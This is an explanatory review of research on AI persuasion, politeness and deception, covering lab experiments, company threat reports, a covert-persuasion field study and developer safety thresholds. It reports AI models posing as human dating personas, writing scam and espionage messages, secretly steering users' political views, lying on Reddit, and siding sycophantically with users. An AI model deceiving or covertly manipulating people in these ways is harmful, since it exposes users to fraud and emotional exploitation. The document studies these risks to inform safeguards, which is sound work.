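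The AI moved opinions by about 13 points more than a neutral conversation did, compared with 8.3 points for the debaters and 6.9 for the canvassers. Debaters who then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool, which showed them what the AI would have written in their place, reached 9.7 points, but the improvement over their earlier results was not statistically significant.

The AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of humans and versions of the AI, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

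The restriction lowered participants' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each out of 100. It also lowered their sense of being understood by 6.8 points and their enjoyment by 6.4. So information is the likelier explanation for the AI's advantage, but part of the loss could have come from a less pleasant conversation.

The human persuaders' accounts of their methods offer little evidence that rapport makes people more persuasive. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

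The most worrying result for misinformation is that people were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' impression that their partner had lied. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. A deceiver who can produce many plausible claims may not need especially good manners to avoid suspicion, at least among strangers in an online study.

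When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, usually about ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### From opinions to actions

Much of the harm in the 2023 warning would require people to act, not just change their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether persuasion led to action by measuring donations to Save the Children, the charity PEPDS had also tried to raise money for. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers, so its manner may have helped increase donations.

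The number of facts may affect people's actions less than their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared eight persuasion strategies and found no reliable relationship between how well a strategy changed opinions and how well it changed behaviour (correlation 0.18, p = 0.68). How much people felt they had learned was strongly related to changes in opinion, but the researchers found that information did not drive changes in behaviour.

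This leaves more room for politeness, which in theory should matter more for requests than for statements of fact. But the available evidence suggests that conversational style may not be a reliable means of manipulation. *Sensed but Not Told* describes recent experiments in which researchers varied a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality in conversations about charity. The changes affected trust and empathy but did not consistently affect donations.

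### A foreign name on the same chatbot

People may distrust foreigners, which is one reason to expect local manners to help a foreign deceiver. *The persuasive power of large language models…* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, July 2026) tested for such distrust in 403 American adults. The researchers introduced a chatbot as either DiscoveryAI, from an American company, or ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both were GPT-4o, which argued against each participant's opinion on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid.

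Before the conversation, participants had less faith in the supposedly Chinese chatbot's integrity and goodwill, though not in its competence. The label made no detectable difference to persuasion. On average, agreement with the chatbot's position rose from 25.4 to 35.8 on a scale from 0 to 100. Some of that rise may have had other causes, because nobody had a neutral conversation for comparison. This does not undermine the comparison between the labels, where the researchers could rule out a difference of 0.28 standard deviations or more, but not a smaller one.

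Participants may have ignored the label because the supposedly Chinese chatbot wrote the same fluent English as the American one, so nothing in the conversation seemed foreign. Local manners may therefore still help a foreign persuader overcome distrust, even though the foreign label alone did not make the chatbot less persuasive. To find out, researchers would have to keep the label the same and vary the chatbot's manners.

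### The missing comparison

The experiments so far suggest that fitting a message to a culture's values helps a little on average, but not everywhere. Responses to one-sided arguments from a chatbot or a set of cards also differ between countries. None of these experiments compared the same claims presented with local manners and with equally polite foreign ones.

Such a test is hard to design because Japanese readers asked whether two messages are equally polite may mark down the one with American manners simply because it is foreign. Researchers could instead ask Americans to rate the politeness of American-style messages and Japanese people to rate Japanese-style ones, then choose a pair with similar scores. They could translate both messages and show both styles to readers in each country. If the Japanese style works better in Japan and the American style works better in the United States,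 cultural fit is a more likely explanation than one style being better everywhere.

To test whether local manners help deceivers more than honest speakers, researchers would need messages with the same number of claims, some true and some false. They would need to measure both beliefs and actions.

A small study would probably miss the effect of local manners. If manners helped as much as adapted values did in the more favourable group of advertising experiments (a correlation of 0.081), researchers would need about 1,200 participants for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the correlation were 0.041, they would need about 4,700. Testing whether manners help false claims more than true ones would take roughly four times as many participants, if that difference were as large as the effect. Yazan and colleagues' experiment with warm and neutral chatbots had 199 participants.

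## Evidence from outside the laboratory

Much of the public evidence that people misuse language models comes from the companies that run them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish threat reports describing accounts they have banned, including who used them and what the users wanted from the model. The companies can read a fraudster's requests, which outsiders rarely can, but they usually cannot see what happens to a message after the fraudster sends it.

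### Cases in which language mattered

One case closely resembles the 2023 warning, although it involves spying rather than fraud. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who tried to recruit informants in Syria. The operator offered to pay for information about army units of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from western China, but knew no Arabic. Anthropic's model, Claude, wrote the messages in Syrian dialect and translated replies during the conversations. It also played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the dialect, the military terms and how well the messages suited the target's psychology.

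Anthropic concluded that this help let someone who did not know Arabic keep up a credible approach to strangers. At least some targets seem to have replied, since Claude advised the operator during conversations. Anthropic did not report whether anyone agreed to become an informant.

In the largest case, a company in China used Claude to build and run more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. The company advertised that all its users were human and instructed Claude never to reveal otherwise. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the company paid to reassure doubtful users by video call.

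Claude wrote about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, an average of up to 94 per person. Users had a quota of messages and could buy more, so the company profited from keeping them talking. Some told the personas about serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character. So many people carried on long conversations with a deceptive chatbot, but Anthropic did not report how much they spent.

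OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to write and translate messages for WhatsApp and Telegram. Its members posed as lovers, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. OpenAI estimated from the scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets. Some messages mentioned victims who had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these losses. OpenAI's earlier *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which scammers posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia and used both an automated chatbot and replies they obtained manually from ChatGPT.

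Anthropic also traced about 70 fake news sites to a French advertising agency, which had used Claude to write or rewrite political articles. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. They once published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other, with the tone changed to suit readers in different regions. Most of the articles that Anthropic identified attracted little visible response.

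However, the agency also rewrote the same stories with opposite political slants for different audiences. Even if the articles had been popular, it would have been hard to tell whether readers liked the local tone or the politics they agreed with.

### Fluency, translation, volume and politeness

These benefits help a deceiver in different ways, though threat reports often describe them together. Translation mattered most in Syria, because someone who can't write Arabic can't approach anyone in it, politely or not. A human translator could have done the same work, but more slowly, and would have known about the plot.

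Fluency means natural wording without mistakes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that wanted AI to make its work "more efficient and error-free". Correct spelling can remove a warning sign even from a message that is not especially polite.

The dating company benefited mainly from volume, since it would otherwise have needed a large staff to write 2.36 million messages in two weeks. Even if each message were no more convincing than a human scammer's, the company could deceive more people by talking to more of them.

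Politeness is harder to find in the reports, but a romance bot that Anthropic described in 2025 comes closer than most cases. According to Wccftech's *Anthropic Flags Alarming Rise In AI-Powered Cybercrime*, scammers on Telegram used it to write persuasive messages and flattering compliments for victims in places including the United States, Japan and Korea. Compliments are a form of positive politeness, and in Japanese and Korean the right level of respect can also change as a couple grow closer, so the bot's task included following local manners. It is much less clear how well the bot did this, or whether victims would have noticed a mistake.

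Other deceivers used aggression or fear rather than politeness. An operator in Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories in Bengali for rural supporters of one political party. The operator wanted them "hot and aggressive", and simple enough for villagers to understand. They were adapted to a local audience, but not to its rules of courtesy. The Cambodian scammers who posed as police officers frightened people by telling them to pay fines for serious crimes.

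A manipulator sometimes needs to match one person's tone rather than a culture's. People linked to an Iranian opposition group had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and imitate his style. They then used a copy of his account to hold political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved. Following Persian norms of politeness would not have been enough, because a friend who suddenly became formal would have aroused suspicion.

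These cases show that people use models to deceive others in languages and dialects the deceivers may not know, but they don't show how many more people the models help them deceive. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), likewise says that reported cases in general illustrate risks without showing how effective the influence is.

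Romance fraud is much older than chatbots, and OpenAI found that the groups it banned were mostly adding AI to schemes they already ran. Some of their victims would have lost money anyway. To measure the effect of using AI, an investigator would need to compare similar targets of the same gang, some of whom received messages written by the model and others messages written by the gang. To measure the effect of politeness, both sets of messages would have to come from the model and differ only in tone. AI companies see the messages but not the bank transfers, so they rarely have the necessary data. Banks seldom know who or what wrote the messages that led to a transfer.

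The cases also can't show how common such misuse is, since Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones. Threat teams look for bad actors, so their reports leave out ordinary assistants that give courteous but mistaken answers.

### Eight weeks with a covertly persuasive assistant

A field experiment can measure a persuasive chatbot's effect in a way that case reports cannot, because it assigns the chatbot to people at random. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when a company quietly steers its own users. This worry had become concrete in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Those insertions were blatant, and the researchers wanted to know what a subtler attempt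 could achieve.

The researchers built an assistant with web search, voice input and other features of commercial chatbots, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting familiar with it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week for the next eight weeks.

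In the stealth group, the assistant argued against each person's existing view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. The control group used an ordinary assistant throughout. The third group also used the ordinary assistant, but at the end they had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their view on basic income.

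Velez and colleagues chose basic income, a subject on which persuasion should be fairly easy. Few Americans have fixed opinions about it, it has supporters in both parties, and it is relevant to everyday conversations about work and money.

Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes about 0.05 points in the intended direction on a five-point scale (0.034 standard deviations), while the single overt conversation moved them about 0.49 points (0.36 standard deviations). The researchers estimate that if the proposal had been on a ballot, stealth persuasion would have shifted 1% of votes and the overt conversation 21%.

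The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It passed a one-sided significance test, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 0.069, and the estimated shift in votes was not significant. Weekly surveys during the experiment detected no effect and no clear sign that one was building.

### Why the gap was tenfold

This is partly because many people never encountered the argument. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen the assistant mention basic income. The researchers then gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested topics about money, to create more chances for the subject to come up. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had encountered it, but it had come up in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

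Velez and colleagues also estimated the argument's effect on people who encountered it. People in the stealth group were 51 percentage points more likely to hear the assistant argue its assigned side. Assuming the argument affected only those who heard it, the researchers put its effect on them at 0.068 standard deviations, which is roughly 0.034 ÷ 0.51.

Timing probably mattered too, since the researchers measured the overt conversation's effect immediately afterwards. The table compares that effect with progressively broader estimates for the stealth group.

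| Estimate | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Overt conversation, measured immediately | 0.36 |
| Stealth, for those who heard the argument and had an opening for it in the last 24 hours | 0.14 |
| Stealth, for those who heard the argument at any time | 0.068 |
| Stealth, for the whole group | 0.034 |

Read from the bottom up, the table suggests that lack of exposure halves the effect, and that a delay before the survey may roughly halve it again. The effect of the delay is less certain, because people who happened to discuss money just before the survey may differ from others in ways unrelated to timing.

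The rest of the gap may come from how little the assistant said about basic income. In a typical stealth conversation, the sentences that named it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt one. This would fit the laboratory finding that conversations with more facts are more persuasive. Repeated attempts did not make up for the shorter content. The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings for persuasion had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views moved no further.

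The two models behind the assistant, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, could persuade people. In a separate survey experiment, one conversation about basic income moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude. Before the main experiment, the researchers also gave the assistant a similar persuasive instruction and paid participants to discuss social media with it. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and much of the effect remained three weeks later.

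Even the restrained version was not fully covert. People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to find the assistant biased and to think it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they had used and trusted it about as much as the control group did. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but would also risk losing more customers.

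The experiment did not test politeness directly, because no group received the same arguments in a different tone. In a suggestive side test, Velez and colleagues took the opening messages of some stealth conversations and generated replies to them under the overt instruction. A program that predicts which replies users prefer rated the stealth replies 0.41 standard deviations higher, even though the stealth treatment persuaded people less. The two kinds of reply also differed in how hard they argued, so this result does not show that an appealing manner does not help persuade people.

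The result may also underestimate how persuasive a specialised chatbot could be. People seldom raise basic income with a general assistant, but they go to a bank's chatbot to talk about money. If that chatbot is covertly set up to recommend one fund, it could promote the fund in nearly every conversation, and politeness might help it avoid suspicion. In other respects, the experiment made persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary life, since the researchers paid people to keep using the assistant and prompted them to discuss economics.

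### The dispute over missing effects

Before this experiment, some writers had already argued that AI persuasion was much less powerful in practice than in the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, called persuasiveness the "easy" part and argued that it is harder to get people's attention, and harder still to change a view they already hold. Simon cites an estimate that a campaign using language models would spend $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The saving is fairly modest because the campaign still has to pay to reach people.

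Data on ordinary use support the point about attention. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. Only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and in about 0.01% users asked for advice on whom to vote for.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the midterms and found none. One campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot reported that 1.7% of them replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 100,000 voters would produce 1,700 replies and only 170 to 340 conversations of that length.

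Tadepalli also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weaker evidence, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and Republicans might have done worse without the advertisements. Unlike a chatbot, an AI-generated advertisement also can't answer a viewer's objections.

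Foreign influence campaigns seem to have had little success either. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how widely content spreads. Some had used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts. Anthropic also gave the French agency's news sites a 2.

An exception in Anthropic's report supports Simon's argument. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic scored 4 because a local radio station broadcast its material every day. Claude helped write the material, but the station supplied the audience. The scale measures reach, not persuasion, so even this score does not show that listeners changed their minds.

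One reply is that successful campaigns may be the ones nobody detects. Anthropic caught some operations before they had built an audience, so their low scores partly reflect early bans. But the reply is hard to test, because its supporters can treat a lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment. They need at least one example of covert persuasion that worked.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, describes a possible example. Researchers in Zurich secretly used GPT-4o to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users invite others to challenge their opinions. The model's accounts seem to have changed more minds than 98% of human users. They lied freely, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. Linch thinks this unethical study resembles real manipulation more closely than a laboratory experiment does.

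However, the forum's users have already asked for counterarguments, which removes the obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli emphasise. The false identities also changed the content of the messages, so the result is not evidence that politeness persuades. Linch still gives more weight to the lack of visible effects elsewhere, and judges that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of an average person and that of an average professional.

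Fraud is a better reply to the sceptics' argument, which Tadepalli limits to politics and social media. An election campaign usually has to change many minds, while a fraudster can make a living from a few victims. Suppose, with invented rates, that a scam reaches 25,000 people, as many as the dating apps did, and one in 1,000 loses $4,000. The scammer takes $100,000 from 25 victims. A campaign with the same reach and success rate would gain only 25 votes. Fraudsters can also choose whom to pursue. People who join a dating app already want a conversation, and a scammer can ignore those who don't reply.

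Politeness could therefore have a serious effect on fraud that is very hard to detect. If local manners raised the scam's success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1.5 in 1,000, they would add 12 or 13 victims and about $50,000 in losses. In an experiment with 1,000 people in each group, we would expect one victim without local manners and one or two with them, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

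## Assessing the risk before a model or method is released

Before release, researchers can control who sees which message, which makes it easier to look for an effect too small to find in fraud cases. Researchers who publish methods and datasets can assess this risk, as can companies that release models. Their assessments range from a paragraph at the end of a paper to experiments with thousands of people.

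### Ethics statements in research on politeness

Mishra and colleagues, who built the donation chatbot PEPDS, acknowledged in their ethics statement that people can use persuasion for personal gain, and wrote that anyone who develops a persuasive chatbot must have an ethical intention. They chose a charity as their cause, and offered their annotated conversations only to people who sign an agreement to use them for research.

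This restriction protects less than it seems to, because the underlying conversations come from a public collection and the paper explains the reward function, including the weights. Someone with worse intentions could rebuild the system from that description, or now just instruct a commercial model to be polite and persuasive. Even with good intentions behind it, PEPDS generated a reply telling a doubtful user that it had worked with the charity for two years.

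By contrast, Mehta and colleagues let anyone reuse PLUM, their set of 1,500 questions in different tones, as long as they give credit. They warn that users could manipulate models through tone, for example by starting with a polite conversation to get better answers for a harmful purpose. They encourage developers to test "tonal robustness" alongside accuracy and safety.

Tonal robustness differs from the property in the 2023 warning, because a model could answer rude and polite users equally well and still make its false answers more believable with a charming tone. The evidence for the danger is mixed. Llama's scores differed by 11.5% between the best and worst tones in English, but across all five models the differences between tones were statistically significant only in Spanish.

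Open access makes sense for harmless questions about quantum physics, and an agreement is an easy precaution for persuasive conversations. However, neither ethics statement estimates how likely misuse is or how much harm it would do.

### A checklist for dual use

Kaffee and colleagues wanted to make this kind of reasoning more systematic. In 2022 they surveyed people who work on language technology and received 48 complete responses. Dual use was somewhat or very important to the research of 77% of respondents, but only 46% thought about it often or always. Most commonly, respondents did nothing to prevent misuse (31.8%). Another 22.7% tried to choose tasks they thought were hard to misuse.

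People who care about misuse were probably more likely to finish the survey, so the field as a whole may be less concerned than these figures suggest. Only three respondents were based in Asia and one in Africa, which seriously limits the survey's usefulness for judging risks that depend on culture.

Respondents also rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Text generation and dialogue systems both averaged 3.8, and translation and multilingual work averaged 3.3. Respondents mentioned manipulation as a possible harm of text generation, but for multilingual work they mentioned only surveillance and crime. Some of these averages come from as few as three answers. Still, specialists in dialogue, persuasion or multilingual work may easily miss a risk that arises from combining the three.

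Kaffee and colleagues based their definition of dual use on Weidinger and colleagues' (2021) early classification of harms from language models. They then used the survey to write a checklist of eight questions. The table applies the checklist to Havaldar and colleagues' collection of rated comments. The answers are illustrative and are not Havaldar and colleagues' own.

| Question | Possible answer |
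|---|---|
| 1. Did you explain the intended use? | Yes: to compare politeness across languages, with possible benefits for teaching and therapy. |
| 2. Could companies or governments use it for surveillance? | Yes. An employer could score the politeness of staff emails. |
| 3. Could it have a military use? | Possibly. An intelligence service could train a model to approach informants politely. |
| 4. Could it help someone harm or oppress a group? | Yes. A filter could treat a minority's manners as rude because they differ from the average rater's. |
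| 5. Could it help someone manipulate people, for example through disinformation? | Yes. A fraudster could train a model to follow local manners. |
| 6. Did you use available resources to limit misuse? | This depends on the researchers. |
| 7. Did your institution provide training on misuse? | This depends on the institution. |
| 8. Did an ethics board review and approve it for dual use? | This depends on the institution. |

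The answers to questions 2 to 5 would be much the same for almost any large collection of conversations. Van Miltenburg's respondent raised this problem with the examples of the hammer and the kitchen sink. The checklist has no question about how likely a misuse is, or how much the dataset would help compared with what is already available.

That comparison can change the assessment even when the answer to question 5 stays "yes". In 2023, models were poor at writing in the style of other languages, so the ratings might have given a fraudster some real help. In 2026, a fraudster would probably find it easier to ask a commercial chatbot for a polite Japanese letter than to train a model on comments from Wikipedia editors.

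Question 8 may also be less useful than it seems. Kaffee and colleagues note that ethics boards in machine learning typically review projects because they involve human participants or annotators, and rarely consider the wider effects on society. A board might therefore check how researchers treated the people who rated the comments, but not what others could do with the ratings. Kaffee and colleagues also discuss another kind of board, which considers effects on society when researchers submit their proposals. In a trial, this kind of board influenced the proposals.

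The checklist is still useful for making researchers explain their reasoning, and Kaffee and colleagues present it only as a starting point. Adding a question about what their work makes possible beyond existing tools would make it more informative. Because the checklist covers deliberate misuse, it would also need a separate question about polite assistants that are simply wrong.

### Checking models against local political culture

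*Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes a more detailed assessment for models that analyse, translate or summarise political debate. The assessment separates the literal meaning of a text from local conventions of argument and from political concepts. In Senegal, for example, the Wolof word *demokaraasi* emphasises solidarity and collective security more than a choice between candidates. A model that follows Wolof manners perfectly could still misunderstand what a speaker wants.

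Zaghouani's table of criteria has eight dimensions. One is pragmatic competence, which includes understanding indirect disagreement. To test it, local annotators would help prepare minimal pairs, texts that differ in only one cue, such as a respectful form of address. Another is democratic safety, which concerns errors that affect people's participation in politics or access to information. Developers would also have to report results separately for each language and genre, so that a failure in one language would be visible even if the average was good.

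Minimal pairs work well for studying politeness because they keep the rest of the message the same. But Zaghouani's framework is conceptual, with no full test on a deployed system, and it is mainly about models that misunderstand a culture. A model that manipulates people politely might score very well on pragmatic competence.

Zaghouani argues that a system should fail on democratic safety if it follows local conventions while amplifying harm. The proposed measures include differences in error rates between groups, which would not detect a lie that persuades every group equally well. They also include red-teaming with scenarios from local politics, in which testers try to make a system cause harm. These scenarios could include a courteous, dishonest campaigner.

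### Developers' thresholds for manipulation

Google DeepMind has gone further than a checklist by linking the release of its models to a threshold for manipulation, introduced in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) defines the threshold as the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with the model. The change must also be likely to add harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The definition gives no figure for a "substantial" change, and the company calls the threshold exploratory.

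Google DeepMind tests a new frontier model before its first external release. If the results reach an alert level set below the threshold, staff examine how close the model is to the threshold and plan a response. A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards, such as monitoring or user verification, and a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body then decides whether to release it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary from outside the company, criticises this reliance on internal judgement and the limited external accountability.

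The threshold is poorly suited to a small effect of politeness, because a model that made fraud slightly more successful could remain below it, and it is the only threshold for manipulation. Version 3.1 added a lower tier for risks that are significant but not severe, and applied it to weapons of mass destruction and to AI research and misalignment, but not to manipulation. The company's other safety rules might apply.

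When Google DeepMind judges the remaining risk, it may also consider whether other public models have the same ability and weaker safeguards. This is reasonable for one company, since withholding its model would prevent little harm if fraudsters could use a competitor's. But if every developer reasoned this way, each could consider the risk it added acceptable while the total risk grew.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of its risk domains. The assessment uses the method from Akbulut and colleagues' three-country experiments. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) writes that these experiments are the foundation for the company's tests of its models. King also announces the release of the materials other researchers would need to repeat the experiments, and cautions that behaviour in the laboratory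 does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

Akbulut and colleagues tested models in direct conversation with people, but not as tools for writing manipulative messages that someone else sends. Their experiments therefore do not cover a fraudster who asks a model for a respectful letter and posts it to a pensioner, although the Syrian and Cambodian cases suggest that this is a common way to use a model's language skills.

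Other developers address persuasion in different kinds of documents. Akbulut and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec of December 2025, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, and a 2024 Anthropic publication on measuring how persuasive models are. These documents serve different purposes from a threshold, because a developer can tell a model not to manipulate people, or measure how well it persuades them, without deciding in advance what result would delay a release.

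The European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice applies to more than one company. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it defines harmful manipulation mainly by harmful outcomes, as the EU's AI Act does. A safety framework from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, is written from a developer's point of view and gives some idea of what a risk assessment involves. It treats harmful manipulation as one of four main risks, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. An earlier version links to the code's safety chapter and also has sections on qualified evaluation teams, independent external assessors and monitoring after release.

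A definition based on outcomes applies whether the manipulator is rude or charming, but someone has to predict the outcome before release. METR's text concerns large-scale harm, so an assessor would have to estimate how many small, polite frauds add up to harm on that scale.

### Why tests leave out courtesy

Akbulut and colleagues measure outcomes, but they also count eight manipulative cues in a model's replies:

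- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false urgency or scarcity
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- blaming an out-group
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception

The eight cues do not include politeness, flattery or rapport. The researchers chose the eight from a longer list by El-Sayed and colleagues after consulting experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. The experts considered these cues the most important for tracking threats to people's ability to think for themselves.

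That is a reason to give priority to the eight whether or not courtesy is harmless. Courtesy usually is harmless, which is another reason to leave it out. Suppose an honest assistant and a manipulative one are both courteous in 95 of every 100 replies. Counting courteous replies would not distinguish them. If a developer trained its models to lower the count, users would get ruder assistants that were no more honest.

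This argument is convincing for "please" and "thank you" but weaker for flattery, which is insincere by definition, and weaker still for false claims of closeness. El-Sayed and colleagues list romantic innuendo and statements of emotional dependence on the user among the ways a model can build trust and rapport. The invented personas on the dating apps could have used these for weeks without frightening anyone or making them feel guilty. PEPDS's invented work for the charity doesn't clearly match any of the eight cues either.

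Another reason for concern comes from the experiments on public policy, where the chatbot told to manipulate used far more of these cues than the one with only a hidden goal but was not detectably more persuasive. Much of both chatbots' influence therefore probably came from something the cues did not capture, which may have been ordinary argument or partly rapport.

The omission would matter most if developers counted cues instead of running experiments on people. Counting cues takes little effort because a second model can do it without any participants. Akbulut and colleagues explain that a strong link between cues and outcomes would make the counts a practical test before release, but they did not find a consistent link. Adding flattery and false closeness to the count seems sensible, but ordinary politeness is better tested by varying it in an experiment.

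### A test that would isolate politeness

Such an experiment could compare three versions of a message: one with local manners, one that is equally polite but foreign in its manners, and a blunt one. The blunt version would show whether politeness helps at all. Half of the messages would make a true claim and half a false one, giving six groups in each country. Japan, Poland and India would be good choices because their manners differ.

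Native speakers should write the messages from a list of facts, since a translation from English might keep English forms of politeness. Other native speakers would rate how polite each version is and check that all three versions make the same claims with the same confidence. The researchers would discard messages whose meaning changed between versions. Havaldar and colleagues' raters often disagreed, so each message would need many raters of different ages and from different regions.

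The false claims used in a test of politeness would have to be harmless. They could, for example, be about invented products, like those in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments. Participants in those experiments had to pass a quiz on the explanation they received at the end, and a test of politeness could require the same. The test should measure belief immediately and again a month later, as well as a small action, such as giving up part of a bonus.

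The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For d = 0.1, each group needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.01, or about 1,570 people. For d = 0.034, the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion in Velez and colleagues' experiment, each group needs about 13,560.

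| Smallest effect to detect (d) | People per group | Six groups in one country | Three countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 9,400 | 28,200 |
| 0.034 | 13,560 | 81,400 | 244,000 |

If people rated their belief on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, these effects would be 2.5 points and slightly less than 1 point. Detecting the smaller effect would require more than three times as many participants as Hackenburg and colleagues' very large British experiment had.

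These figures are only illustrative. They assume that each person reads one message, and researchers could recruit fewer people by showing each person several claims. But detecting a difference of 0.1 between the effect on false claims and the effect on true ones would take about 3,140 people per group.

Even the largest version might not detect an effect that matters to a fraudster. Detecting the rise from 1 to 1.5 victims in 1,000 in the earlier scam example would take about 78,000 people per group, and no ethics board should approve a study that defrauds its participants. A donation or a request for advice is a safer outcome to test, but people may be more careful with their savings than with a small bonus.

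If the results showed that both polite versions worked equally well, and better than the blunt one, there would be no reason to single out culturally adapted models. If local manners made true and false claims more believable by the same amount, developers should concentrate on reducing false answers, because restricting politeness would also make good advice less convincing. If local manners mainly made false claims more believable, there would be a much stronger reason to limit who can use an adapted model, and for what.

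This experiment would measure how people respond to a fixed set of messages, so one run in each language could inform decisions about many models. By contrast, developers have to repeat tests of a model's abilities as their models improve. Few teams that publish a politeness dataset could afford the experiment alone, but a public body or a group of companies could share the cost.

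## Safeguards in models, products and law

No one seems to have run such an experiment, but developers and governments already have safeguards against deception and manipulation. These mostly target insults, dangerous advice and obvious fraud, so they may work well against those problems and still miss a polite falsehood.

### Staying accurate in a polite tone

The easiest safeguard to add is an instruction that tells a model when to be warm. Shi and colleagues, who dispute that warmth itself makes models less accurate, tested eight such instructions. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm all the time lowered its score on general facts from 73% to 62%. An instruction to be warm about feelings but direct about facts gave the best score of the eight and lowered the mathematics score by only about 1 point. So a model can be considerate without getting more facts wrong, at least on plain questions.

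Getting models to disagree with users was harder. On a test of sycophancy, GPT-4o-mini sided with the user at least 89% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B at least 77% of the time, whichever instruction they received. The same instruction could also have opposite effects on different tasks. Instructing Llama to be constantly warm raised its mathematics score from 39% to 65% but lowered its medical reasoning score from 43% to 22%.

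Training gave mixed results too. Shi and colleagues trained models on examples with a tone suited to each subject. About 40% of the examples were direct, 29% professional, 17% warm and 15% firm, with the firm tone used for users who wanted the model to agree with them. After this training, Llama resisted siding with the user in only 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%. In a preliminary experiment with another small model, a reward centred on empathy made the model more empathetic but worse at recalling facts and sticking to its own beliefs. Shi and colleagues suggest that future rewards should score empathy and correctness together.

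Users' emotions also affect how models answer. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 questions, producing 13,312 versions. Models contradicted their own beliefs less often when the user was emotional, but their medical reasoning got worse in five of six comparisons. Llama's score fell from 43% to 29% before any extra training, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering. Such a reply is polite and not false, but it doesn't give the user the medical fact.

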